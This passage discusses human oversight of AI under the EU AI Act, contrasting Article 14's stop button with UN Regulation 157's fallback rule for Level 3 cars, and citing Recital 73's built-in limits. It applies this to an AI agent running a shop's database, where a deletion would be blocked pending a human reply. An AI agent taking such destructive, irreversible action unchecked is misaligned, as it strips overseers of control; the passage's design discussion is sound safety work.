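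The stop button helps an overseer who has noticed a problem. UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to reach a safe state by themselves when nobody responds, but Article 14 has no such requirement for AI systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory introduction, comes closer. It calls for AI systems to have, where appropriate, built-in limits that they cannot override. A company could apply this to the shop's database by blocking the deletion unless someone replies, and by telling the agent in advance how to reopen the shop if nobody does.
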